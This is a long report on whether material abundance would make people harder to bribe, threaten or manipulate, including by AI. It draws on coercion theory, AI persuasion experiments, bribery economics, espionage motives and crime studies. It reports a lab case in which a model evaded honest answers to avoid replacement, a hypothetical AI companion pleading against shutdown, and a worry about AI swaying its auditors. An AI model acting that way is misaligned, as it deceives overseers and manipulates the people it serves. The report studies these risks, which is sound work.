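# How material abundance would change people's vulnerability to manipulation and coercion by AI

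## The question, its terms and the argument to be tested

Material abundance is a condition in which everyone can have the goods and services they need without having to earn them. Advanced AI might bring it about by making most of those goods and services very cheap to produce. The same technology gives the people who control it new ways to influence others, and may also give them to AI systems pursuing their own aims. No study has directly tested whether people who no longer need money would be harder to bribe, threaten, deceive or flatter. The indirect evidence comes from the economics of crime, experiments with cash and lottery wealth, and research on AI persuasion and manipulation.

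Suppose a hospital records manager can open the patient database to outside software, and an influencer wants her to do it. An influencer here means an AI system, or people using one, trying to change what a person believes or does. The influencer might offer her two years' salary, tell her she will lose her job if she refuses, or threaten to publish messages from an affair. Or the AI companion she has talked to every evening for a year might plead that its maker will shut it down unless she helps.

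If she never needed money again, the bribe would tempt her much less, though perhaps still somewhat, since she may want things well beyond what she needs. The threat to her job would no longer put her rent and food at risk, but she could still lose her colleagues and her standing among them. The threat of exposure would work as before. So would the plea, and it may work better if she has more empty evenings.

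### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion means changing a person's belief or choice by giving reasons the person can weigh. Manipulation means changing one by exploiting, often covertly, a weakness in how the person decides. Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse.

Philosophers disagree about the boundaries of all three terms, especially manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups theories of manipulation into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Guilt trips and nagging count against some theorists' view that manipulation is always hidden, because the target usually notices both. The companion's plea is also open. It resembles the entry's example of emotional blackmail, in which one person makes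 it clear that the other will lose a friendship by refusing. The plea also looks a little like a threat, but the encyclopedia's separate entry on coercion excludes emotional manipulation, disapproval and wheedling from that word's narrow sense, and this report does the same.

A bribe fits none of the three definitions well. It gives a reason to comply, but one that the influencer has created. It is easier to understand as an offer, the counterpart of a threat. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article began the modern debate, called the point of comparison the baseline. He distinguished a statistical baseline, the course of events one would normally expect, from a moral one, the course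 that morality requires. He gives the example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick chose between the baselines by asking which course of events the slave would prefer. Since the slave would prefer a life without beatings, he counted the proposal as a threat.

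Alan Wertheimer tied coercion to morality more closely. On his 1987 theory, a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful and the victim is entitled to give in to it. Someone told to kill or have their flowers trampled is not entitled to kill, but someone told to damage a car or lose an arm may be entitled to damage the car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought several baselines were useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue.

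Abundance matters to these distinctions because it moves the baseline. Suppose a firm or a government tells people that it will house and feed them if they support it. This is an offer if they have no claim to food and housing and do not normally receive them, but if they are entitled to both and normally receive them, it is a threat to take them away, on either of Nozick's baselines. Abundance should also prevent some proposals that philosophers have found hard to classify. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's dying child needs, but only if she sleeps with him. Feinberg thought an offer could coerce when refusing it leaves someone with an unacceptable outcome. If the treatment were free to everyone, the millionaire could not use it as leverage.

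### Power as dependence

What the millionaire loses in that case is leverage: the power one party has over another because it can give, withhold or destroy something the other cares about. The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out the idea in general form. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed that one person's dependence on another rises with how much they care about goals the other can help or hinder, and falls with how easily they can reach those goals elsewhere. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

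P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Emerson left it to measurement to settle how the two ingredients of dependence combine, so the equation gives the direction in which power changes but not the amount. It also treats power as a property of a relationship, so the hospital's director has power over the records manager but none over a stranger in the street. Emerson applied the theory to more than material goods, and wrote that the things at stake could range "from oil resources to ego-support". In one of his examples, a person depends on another for love and respect, so the other can draw him into crimes he would normally resist.

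A dependent person can reduce another person's power over them by caring less about what that person controls or by finding it elsewhere. Emerson added two other remedies. The stronger party may come to value something the weaker one provides, or may lose alternatives when weaker parties band together. He distinguished all four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker person changes their values so that obeying hurts less. They feel relief but remain just as exposed to the next demand. A user who has come to see an AI companion's requests as perfectly reasonable is in this position.

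### What abundance removes and what it leaves

Emerson's two ingredients help distinguish three conditions that people commonly group together as abundance. The first is higher income, which makes any further sum of money matter less. The second is a secure floor, a standard of living that no person, firm, state or AI system can take away. The third is freedom from dependence on any one provider, which means that a person can get the same goods from another.

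A person can have one of these without another. An executive with a large salary and a large mortgage has a high income but no floor. Someone who lives very well on a payment from a single government or AI company has everything she needs, but that one party can stop the payment. By Emerson's rule she is highly dependent, because she cares a great deal about the payment and can't get it elsewhere. Material abundance as defined above guarantees only that people can have what they need, and doesn't specify who could withdraw it. A higher income would make the bribe easier for the records manager to resist, but she would need a secure floor to better resist the threat to her livelihood.

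The goods that abundance leaves scarce are scarce in different ways. Status is a person's rank in the esteem of a group, so one person can rise only if another falls. Reputation is what others believe about a person's conduct and character. It has no fixed total, since everyone in a town can be known to be honest, but it is a source of leverage because people cannot control what others believe about them. Attention is the time and notice that others give. Human attention is limited by the hours in a day, while AI systems can produce something that resembles it in any quantity. AI could act on status by conferring or denying rank, on reputation by spreading a damaging story, and on attention by offering company.

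### The argument and its rival

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises:

1. Much of the leverage that people have over one another works through material need.
2. Material abundance removes that need.
3. Status, reputation and attention stay scarce.
4. AI can supply or threaten them cheaply.

The conclusion is that people would still be vulnerable, but to different kinds of pressure. Those who could no longer bribe or starve people into compliance would shame them, flatter them and keep them company instead.

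That conclusion has a weak reading, that some vulnerability survives abundance, and a strong one, that social leverage grows to replace the material leverage that is lost. The weak reading is close to obvious, but the four premises do not establish the strong one. Nothing in Emerson's account implies that a person's dependence on one good rises because her dependence on another has fallen. For total vulnerability to stay the same, people would have to care more about esteem and company once their material needs were met, or influencers would have to redirect their efforts and succeed about as often as before. The rival conclusion is that total vulnerability falls. On this view, material leverage disappears, social leverage stays roughly as strong as it was, and a person whose material needs are secure can also more easily leave a bad employer, sit out a scandal or take time over a decision.

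Bribery, vote buying, property crime and fraud test the first premise, because if material need drives them, all four should change when people gain or lose money. The second premise depends on whether providers use their power over the people they provide for. The third depends on how far people's desire for status is fixed, and the fourth on the cases of blackmail, fabricated evidence and AI companions. The choice between the strong conclusion and its rival depends mostly on what influencers and their targets do when one means of influence stops working.

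### What AI persuasion can do now

The premise that AI can command social goods with little effort gets some of its plausibility from a broader belief that AI systems are very good at influencing people. The evidence for that belief has grown quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, found too little evidence to say that language models and humans differ overall in persuasiveness, and its results varied greatly between settings. Two months later, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI systems in experiments were often at least as effective as non-expert humans at changing people's views. In the largest study it tabulates, with 76,977 participants, AI moved opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points.

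Newer experiments have matched AI against professional persuaders and competitive debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The researchers later let many of them study and practise against the AI that had beaten them.

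| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' lead seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants barely distinguished true claims from false ones. This makes it hard in practice to separate persuasion from manipulation, because a person who faces about 37 factual claims in 15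 minutes is receiving reasons but cannot weigh most of them.

An influencer who wants access or a signature needs a person to act, not just to agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation with an AI system raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause. On this evidence, AI is good at getting people to act when they are already partly willing. But signing a petition is much easier and less risky than opening a patient database to an outsider.

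There are good reasons to doubt that such effects carry over into ordinary life. They fade with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from their policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The message also has to reach people, and Bengio and colleagues point out that distributing it often costs more than producing it. They add that outside the laboratory people hear competing views and have more to lose from being wrong.

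The most realistic test so far supports the doubters. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation on the subject (0.36). Four in ten of this covert group never encountered the argument, and even those who did moved little. Users in the group were also more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and less willing to go on using it. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company that trained a model to persuade might have more effect. Still, it seems fairly clear that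 current AI is a strong persuader when people openly discuss an issue with it, but a weak one when it has to work the issue into a conversation about something else. Personal conversation that goes on for months may have a different effect.

A larger gap for the question of abundance is that the AI had no leverage over participants in any of these experiments. No participant risked losing a job or a friend, or having a secret exposed. The experiments measure what AI can do with arguments, information and encouragement, and there is little reason to think a secure income protects people against those. They offer only indirect support for the idea that AI can cheaply supply or threaten status, reputation and attention.

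### Who is doing the influencing

The effect of abundance also depends on who the influencer is. Most of the cases that Bengio and colleagues document involve people using AI for their own ends: criminals after money or sensitive information, political actors spreading their views, and companies selling things. Abundance would affect many of these influencers as well as their targets, because a fraudster who can have whatever he needs has less reason to defraud anyone. It would have less effect on people who seek power or rank.

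An AI system might also pursue aims of its own. Researchers have seen a mild version of this in a laboratory experiment that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. The experimenters instructed the model Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its operators were about to replace it. The model reasoned that an honest answer might help them shut it down, and gave a vague one. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related worry that AI systems with the wrong objectives could sway the judgement of the people who audit them. Such a system would want compliance, access or support from a human, such as a password, a favourable review or a vote against switching it off. General prosperity would not weaken that aim, but only change which offers and threats were worth making to that person.

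## Bribes and paid help: does a richer person cost more to buy?

Abundance ought to weaken the bribe more than the influencer's other three approaches to the hospital records manager. This is because the marginal utility of money, or how much better off one more unit of money makes a person, usually falls as people get richer. How much harder the manager becomes to bribe depends on how fast it falls, what else she stands to lose, and how rich the briber is.

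### Becker's model

Economists usually assume that an offender chooses in the same way as anyone else. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using their time and resources in some other way. Utility is a measure of how well off an outcome leaves someone, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Offenders have the same basic motives as other people on this account, but different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

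EU = p U(Y − f) + (1 − p) U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and Y is the income from the offence, including any psychological gain or loss. Offending becomes less attractive when p or f rises, or when the person can earn more legally.

For the records manager, Y includes the bribe, reduced by any guilt she would feel. The probability p is the chance that the hospital traces the leak to her and a court convicts her, and f covers a fine or time in prison. She compares this gamble with keeping her job and a clear conscience. Besides offering more money, an influencer could therefore help her hide the leak, which lowers p, or persuade her that it is harmless, which raises Y at no expense.

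### Working out the bribe

The effect of wealth is easiest to see if everything that counts against the act is a single fixed cost in utility, k. If her wealth is W, the smallest bribe b that will do satisfies

U(W + b) − k = U(W)

With k at 0.1, how the bribe changes with wealth depends on the shape of U. Economists often use logarithmic utility, under which a person ten times as rich gets a tenth as much from an extra unit of money. The bribe is then b = W(e^k − 1), or about 10.5 per cent of her wealth, however rich she is. If instead U = −1/W, a person ten times as rich gets only a hundredth as much from the extra unit, and the bribe is b = kW²/(1 − kW). The two bribes are close at wealth 1, where both curves give an extra unit of money the same value.

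| Her wealth | Bribe needed, logarithmic utility | Bribe needed, utility −1/W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 81 |
| 10 | 1.05 | No sum is enough |

The last entry arises because a utility of −1/W is always below zero. At wealth 10 it is −0.1, so any payment, however large, would raise her utility by less than 0.1. The act would lower it by 0.1, so no payment could make up for it.

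A higher price protects her only if the briber can't easily pay it. With logarithmic utility, a briber who has also become ten times richer needs to spend the same share of its wealth as before. If AI makes its owners a thousand times richer and everyone else ten times richer, the owners could buy her with a hundredth of the share it used to take. With the steeper curve, the gap in wealth eventually stops mattering, because no bribe is large enough once her wealth passes 10. So whether general prosperity protects people from rich bribers depends a good deal on whether money keeps some value for those who already have a lot of it. U4's *Pay for honesty?* (2008), a brief from an anti-corruption resource centre, points out that corruption is common at every income level, which counts against the idea that people become impossible to bribe at any ordinary level of wealth.

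The same arithmetic applies to threats. At wealth 10 on the steeper curve, no bribe is enough to make her do the act, but she would do it to avoid losing half of what she has. So she needs a secure floor as well as a high income.

### Why the theory is ambiguous

The calculation assumes that k stays fixed while wealth changes. *The Supply of Legal and Illegal Activity* (Block and Heineke, 1973) criticised Becker and others for turning guilt and effort into sums of money without asking how those sums vary with wealth. It defined the wealth equivalent of an illegal act, in effect the bribe that would just induce someone to do it. No such sum exists for a person of "absolute honesty", however desperate. The woman at wealth 10, by contrast, refuses because money can do so little for her, and she would have had a price when she was poorer.

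Block and Heineke thought that the wealth equivalent most likely rises with wealth, as it does in the table. But they also showed that if it stays at the same number of dollars, and people become more willing to take a gamble of a given size as they get richer, then crime increases with wealth. They called this disturbing and doubted that the assumption of a constant sum held widely. Without that assumption, they couldn't determine from the theory whether crime would rise or fall with wealth.

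The same utility curves that make a richer person more expensive to bribe also make a fine less of a deterrent, so she is more willing to gamble. Suppose the manager with logarithmic utility has no qualms and is offered 0.6 for an act that carries an even chance of a fine of 1.1. At wealth 1 she refuses, because getting caught would halve what she has. At wealth 10 she would end up with either 9.5 or 10.6, and she accepts. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2023) cites Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo's 1972 model of tax evasion, along with Block and Heineke's work, for the point that crime can rise with wealth when people become more willing to gamble as they get richer.

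Becker measured what a prisoner loses as forgone earnings plus the value they place on their lost freedom and consumption, so a year in prison is generally a greater loss to someone who could earn more outside. With material abundance, a person who didn't have to earn would lose little by being unable to work, but would lose a more comfortable life.

Money might also keep its value for longer than either curve suggests. Even if everyone has enough food, housing and medicine, people can still spend money on status, for instance by outbidding one another for the best house in town. They would then use a bribe to raise their status instead of to buy necessities.

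### What happens when officials earn more

Studies of officials' pay come closest to testing this on real bribes. The usual argument for paying officials well, which Becker and George Stigler modeled in 1974, is that officials who earn more than they could elsewhere have something to lose if they are caught. A pay rise also makes them need the money less, which is a separate mechanism.

Buenos Aires cracked down on corruption in its public hospitals in 1996 and 1997. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) uses the prices that the hospitals paid for basic, uniform supplies as a sign of corruption. Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months, then gradually rose again, but stayed 10 per cent below their level before the crackdown. In the first phase, when purchasing managers could expect the closest scrutiny, higher pay for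 them made no difference to prices. In the last phase, when auditing was at an intermediate level, higher pay was associated with lower prices. The elasticity was just over 0.2, so 10 per cent more pay went with prices about 2 per cent lower.

Higher pay does not seem to have reduced graft when no one faced consequences. U4 reports that purchasing managers at 33 of the city's hospitals earned an average of $1,295 a month, about $375 more than they could expect in another job. An earlier analysis found no relation between this premium and the prices a hospital paid. While the city's health department was collecting the data, it did not investigate, discipline or dismiss any managers. In Venezuela, researchers found that hospitals that paid their purchasing managers more also paid more for supplies. Staff there estimated only a 31 per cent chance that graft would be detected, and 40 per cent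 of hospitals had never looked into possible graft. The researchers suspected that some directors and purchasing managers were colluding to take money from their hospitals through both high salaries and graft.

If better-paid managers had wanted extra money less, higher pay should have reduced overcharging whether or not anybody was checking. Fear of losing a good job explains the pattern better. Abundance would weaken that fear too, which is a reason to doubt that it will make people harder to bribe. A manager who could live well without her salary would have less reason to protect it, unless she valued the work or the people she did it with. The evidence is limited, because overpriced supplies can reflect incompetence as well as kickbacks, and earning another $375 a month is very different from never needing money again.

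Ghana made a larger change in pay in July 2010, when the government doubled police salaries, partly to reduce bribery on the roads. It left other officials' pay alone. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, used records from 2,147 trucks on the route between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou in Burkina Faso. Drivers whose papers were in order wrote down how long each official delayed them and how much they paid. The researchers compared the change in police behaviour with changes among customs officers on the same road and officials across the border.

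Bribery did not fall after the pay rise. Relative to customs officers, the police spent about 1.6 minutes (19 per cent) longer seeking a bribe at each stop and took about 25 per cent more money, or some 25 US cents on an average bribe of just under a dollar. They let 19 per cent of trucks go without paying, up from 10 per cent before the rise, but they also stopped trucks more often, and the number of bribes per trip stayed the same. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang urge some caution about the sums, because police bribes may already have been rising faster than customs bribes, but they point out that even then the pay rise did not reduce them.

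Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang prefer the explanation that officers compare their income with a target, and that the pay rise increased that target by more than it increased their pay. They credit the idea to Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra, who told them that the higher salary had made policemen more important people, and that important people needed incomes to match. They also consider that relatives may demand more from a better-paid officer, but doubt that this explains the whole effect.

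If Kofi's explanation is right, Ghana is a poor guide to general abundance, because the police moved up relative to other civil servants, while abundance would raise everyone together and leave nobody more important than before. The officers were also still far from rich, they were extorting money rather than accepting it from an outsider, and the government had not stepped up enforcement. The case does show that a large rise in income, without much chance of punishment, need not make officials less corrupt. Research elsewhere is also inconclusive. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, describes the evidence on raising officials' pay as mixed, and *Money matters*, a study of pay and corruption prevention, calls the empirical link "surprisingly weak".

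### What American spies wanted

Espionage is closer than small, routine checkpoint bribes to what an influencer would want from the records manager, because the insider betrays an employer's trust at great personal risk. Discussions of spies' motives often use the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to the memoirs of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

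In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, a study for the US Department of Defense, Herbig (2017) compared 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947, grouped by when they began. She used published sources to assign each of them a main motive.

| Main motive, per cent of people | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44 | 63 | 37 |
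| Divided loyalties | 22 | 18 | 35 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| Ingratiation | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Coercion | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Divided loyalties, which means putting another country or cause before the United States, is the closest of these motives to ideology. Ingratiation means spying to win or keep somebody's favour, often a lover's or a friend's. Ego was hardly ever the main motive, but it became more common as a contributing one. When Herbig counted every motive each person had, recognition rose from 2 per cent of all motives in the earliest group to 13 per cent in the latest.

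If abundance had prevented every case in the latest group in which money was the main motive, and changed nothing else, 63 per cent of the spies would have remained. Money was the only motive for just 7 of the 67 people in that group. Sixty-eight per cent were paid nothing, but this is weaker evidence about motives than it seems, because about half of the unpaid spies in the whole study were caught before they could deliver anything. The figures cover only people whom the authorities identified, and assigning motives to them took considerable judgement. Some of the change over time comes from Herbig's wider definition of espionage, which includes leaks and illegal exports as well as classic espionage.

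Even the spies who most wanted money may not have wanted it out of material need. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who became a millionaire by spying for Moscow, first did it for $50,000 to pay off debts. He later explained why the money mattered to him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." A psychiatrist whom Herbig cites interviewed three other spies who wanted money and came to a similar view, that fear of failure usually lies behind this motive. Abundance would clear the debts but might not remove the fear.

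Coercion disappeared for reasons that had little to do with income. Herbig attributes the change to the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe, where people's relatives had been exposed to threats, and to growing acceptance of homosexuality, which people had feared having exposed. Both developments protected people by removing something that could be used to threaten them.

An influencer also needs only one willing employee, whatever the average employee would do. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, was hoping for a lucrative consulting job when he met Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese intelligence contact. Kuo took him to restaurants and to Las Vegas, paid for his gambling, and talked of making him a partner in a new defence firm in Taiwan. Kuo first asked for publicly available reports and later for classified ones. A society could guarantee everyone's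 needs and still have people who, like Bergersen, want gambling money and a more impressive career.

### Hiring people who don't know what they are helping

Kuo's other source, James Fondren, was a retired Air Force officer whose new consulting business had no clients. He agreed to write opinion papers for someone Kuo described as an academic friend in Hong Kong. He wrote about 30 over eleven years, for $800 to $1,500 each, and continued after he returned to a government job with a Top Secret clearance. Herbig doubts that Fondren believed everything Kuo told him. But the arrangement shows how someone can make a betrayal feel less wrong by making it look like ordinary paid work.

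AI makes it easier to set up arrangements of this kind in large numbers. In 2026, services appeared that let AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) hire and pay people. Most of these jobs may be innocent, since an agent that can't collect a parcel or photograph a building has an obvious reason to pay someone who can. But the person hired sees only one piece of the plan and may be unable to tell what it is for.

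The influencer can reduce k in the bribe calculation by hiding the act's purpose or dividing up the work. With the steeper curve and wealth of 10, nobody will accept any amount of money for a job that lowers their utility by 0.1. If the job is split among ten people, so that each loses only 0.01, each will accept about 1.1, and the influencer pays about 11 in total. This assumes that guilt divides as evenly as the work. People who suspect nothing may feel no guilt, in which case the influencer pays only the going rate for the task.

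One recent operation relied on staff of this sort, though people rather than an AI agent hired them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) describes accounts that OpenAI had banned. By OpenAI's account, Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The local staff gave the operation a real organisation with real people in it, which software could not easily supply.

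People who run errands for strangers online presumably do it mostly for the money, so they should become scarcer and more expensive to hire if nobody needs to earn. Some would probably still do it. Earlier research on Swedish lottery players, summarised by Cesarini and colleagues, found that winners cut back their work at once, but only modestly. However, those winners still lived among people who went to work every day, and most had not won enough to stop working for good.

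A job at a research centre is less likely to lose its appeal. The staff may have needed their salaries, but the job also offers colleagues, a title and work that seems worth doing. People who no longer had to earn a living might take it for those reasons alone, and more people would have the time. Some help already needs no payment, as Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments showed.

The technology that produced the abundance would also do many of the errands. An influencer with capable robots would have little reason to hire anyone to carry a parcel, and would want people mainly for what machines could not provide, such as a password, a signature or a trusted name. The records manager can provide this kind of help. Her price depends on what she stands to lose by helping, not on the market rate for an hour's work, and because she controls access to the database, the job can't be split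 among ten strangers. The influencer could still disguise the request or approach it in small steps, as Kuo did with Bergersen, and offer her friendship or a better position.

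## What crime research shows when people gain or lose money

Too few people betray their employers to measure how wealth affects that decision. Ordinary crime is much more common, and several countries keep records that let researchers follow large numbers of people after luck or a new law has made them richer or poorer. The results seem to conflict. Swedes who won the lottery did not commit less crime, and neither did unemployed Finns who received a basic income, but young Americans who lost their disability benefits committed more theft and other crimes that bring in money.

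### Swedish lottery winners

Courts convict poor people more often than rich people, even in countries with generous welfare states. A Swedish man in the lowest tenth of incomes is five times as likely to be convicted over a five-year period as one in the highest tenth. This might be because poor people lack money, or because something else, such as leaving school early or acting on impulse, leads to both low income and crime.

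A lottery helps separate the two explanations because it makes people richer at random. Cesarini and colleagues matched 280,783 adult Swedish players to the national register of convictions and compared people whose winnings differed only by luck. In one lottery, for example, they compared savers who had won the same number of prizes in the same monthly draw.

In a study of Swedish lottery players, the chance of a conviction within seven years was 0.28 percentage points higher for each million kronor won (about $150,000), compared with an average of 2.73 per cent. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The study rules out a fall of more than 0.16 points, about 6 per cent of the average, and poorer players responded no differently from richer ones. It also converted each prize into the yearly income it would provide over 20 years, and ruled out an effect even a fifth as large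 as the relationship between income and crime in the Swedish population. Most of that relationship must have some cause other than how much money adults have.

The evidence on crime for gain is weaker. About 60 per cent of the players with a conviction had one for a traffic offence, and only 22 per cent had one for a crime with an economic motive. The estimated effect on economic crime was a rise of 0.04 percentage points from an average of 0.6 per cent. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 30 per cent to a rise of about 45 per cent, so the study could have missed a fairly large drop in theft and fraud.

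### Finland's basic income trial

Aaltonen, Kaila and Nix (2025), in *The Impacts of Guaranteed Basic Income on Crime Perpetration and Victimization*, studied people who were much more likely to offend. In 2017 and 2018 the Finnish government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people 560 euros a month without conditions. Another 173,222 stayed on the usual benefits. Over the two years, the police suspected 20.5 per cent of this comparison group of at least one crime. The share was about half a percentage point higher among the recipients, a difference well within the margin of error, and the study rules out a fall of more than about 5 per cent.

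Criminal charges did not fall either, and recipients were as likely as others in the trial to become victims of crime. The estimated effect on property crime was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error included a fall of nearly a fifth.

Aaltonen and colleagues conclude that wealthy countries need other ways to reduce crime. But the trial raised people's incomes by much less than 560 euros a month. The payment replaced an unemployment benefit worth about the same after tax, and people in both groups could claim further help, such as a housing allowance. Recipients' disposable income rose by about 1,500 euros a year, or roughly a tenth. Those with the best job prospects gained between 2,500 and 4,000 euros because they kept the payment on top of their wages, but their offending didn't change noticeably either.

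For most recipients, the trial did more to make their income secure than to increase it. Finnish authorities can suspend the benefits of jobseekers who don't follow their employment plan, for example by missing a training programme, but they could not do this to people on the basic income. The trial therefore comes fairly close to testing what happens when a minimum income becomes more secure but no larger. Over two years, it had no visible effect on crime. One likely reason is that the ordinary Finnish system already kept most people from destitution.

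### Young Americans who lost disability benefits

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is an American programme that pays cash to poor people with disabilities, including children. In 1996 Congress ordered the authorities to reassess children on the programme when they turned 18, using the stricter rules for adults. The law applied to those who turned 18 after 22 August that year. Nearly everyone who turned 18 earlier stayed on the programme without a review, so teenagers born a few weeks apart had very different chances of losing the money.

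Deshpande and Mueller-Smith, in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* (2022), used this cut-off to estimate the effect of losing benefits. Those who came off the programme received nearly $10,000 a year less in benefits than those who stayed on it. Over the next two decades, the loss raised the number of charges for crimes that bring in money by 60 per cent, from 0.63 to 1.0 per person. This category included theft, burglary, robbery, fraud and forgery, drug dealing and prostitution. Charges for all other crimes rose by about 10 per cent, which could be due to chance.

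Theft charges nearly doubled. Among women, charges for fraud and forgery rose by 150 per cent, mostly for things like bad cheques and identity theft. Some people found work instead. The loss raised the share earning at least $15,000 in a given year by 4.4 percentage points, and the share ever charged with an income-generating crime by 9.3 points. The chance of spending time in prison in a given year rose from 4.7 to 7.6 per cent.

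Deshpande and Mueller-Smith tested several explanations besides the need for money. Young people who lost SSI usually lost their public health insurance too, but the effect on crime was no smaller in places where poor adults could get insurance or cheap treatment in other ways. Young people who lost SSI also had less to lose by going to prison, since a long sentence ends SSI payments, and prosecutors may have been harder on people without benefits. Either explanation should have led to more charges for violent crimes as well, but that increase was small and uncertain.

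The effect on crime lasted much longer than the difference in benefits. By 2007 to 2012, many people in the comparison group had also left the programme, and the gap in SSI receipt had shrunk from 45 percentage points to 14. Over the same period, the effect on the chance of a charge for income-generating crime grew from 3.6 percentage points to 5.7. The recession that began in 2007 seems to have led some people who had previously worked to turn to crime. Others had never stopped, and almost nobody who had first responded with crime later moved to steady legal work. Providing an income floor later in life may not undo the harm of having gone without one at 18.

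### A secure floor or plenty?

These findings are consistent if losing the money they need to live on pushes people into crime, while extra money beyond what they need has little effect on crime. The young Americans lost a large part of what they had to live on. The Swedes and Finns could fall back on a welfare state whether or not they won a prize or got a place in the trial.

If this reading is right, running short of cash should increase financially motivated crime even among people whose yearly income stays the same. Research on the benefit payment cycle by Foley, by Carr and Packham, and by Watson and colleagues, among others, supports this. As Cesarini and colleagues summarise it, such crime seems to rise towards the end of the cycle, when recipients are running out of money. Differences between populations can't easily explain this, because the same people are on benefits all month.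 But some of these crimes might have happened anyway, a week or two later. The money also brings harm when it arrives, since drug crime and domestic violence are higher around payday.

Giving money to people who are short of it can probably also reduce crime. Akee and colleagues studied American families who received a share of casino profits. An extra $4,000 a year for four years made a child 17.9 percentage points less likely to have committed a minor crime by age 21, though the margin of error was wide. Cesarini and colleagues calculated that a similar sum would have almost no effect on crime among the children of Swedish lottery players. Watson and colleagues found that the yearly dividend Alaska pays residents from a public fund led to fewer property crimes but more disorderly conduct.

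Experiments in the 1970s that gave payments to released American prisoners are harder to interpret. Cesarini and colleagues cite them as evidence that income support can reduce crime. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith cite work by the same researchers as evidence that the payments increased reoffending, probably because they discouraged work. Both effects may be real, since a payment can remove a reason to steal and also leave someone with more idle time.

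The three main studies may also have found different results because the people in them were too different to compare. The Americans were 18, poor and disabled, while the lottery players were on average middle-aged and about as law-abiding as other Swedes. The Finnish result weakens this explanation, because the people in that trial offended often and the money still did not change their offending. But they were between 25 and 58, and money may matter most at the start of adult life.

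How long the money lasts explains less. Two years of basic income had no clear effect on crime, perhaps because that is too short to change how anyone lives, but neither did large lottery prizes, which can last for decades. A shortage of a week or two within the payment cycle, however, seems to be enough to affect crime.

A more serious possibility is that people react more strongly to losing money than to gaining it, however much they have to begin with. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the SSI study lists this as an open question. The casino payments suggest that gains can matter too, at least for some families. But none of the three main studies looked at people who lost money and remained comfortable, so they can't show how someone used to plenty would react to losing half of it while still having enough to live on.

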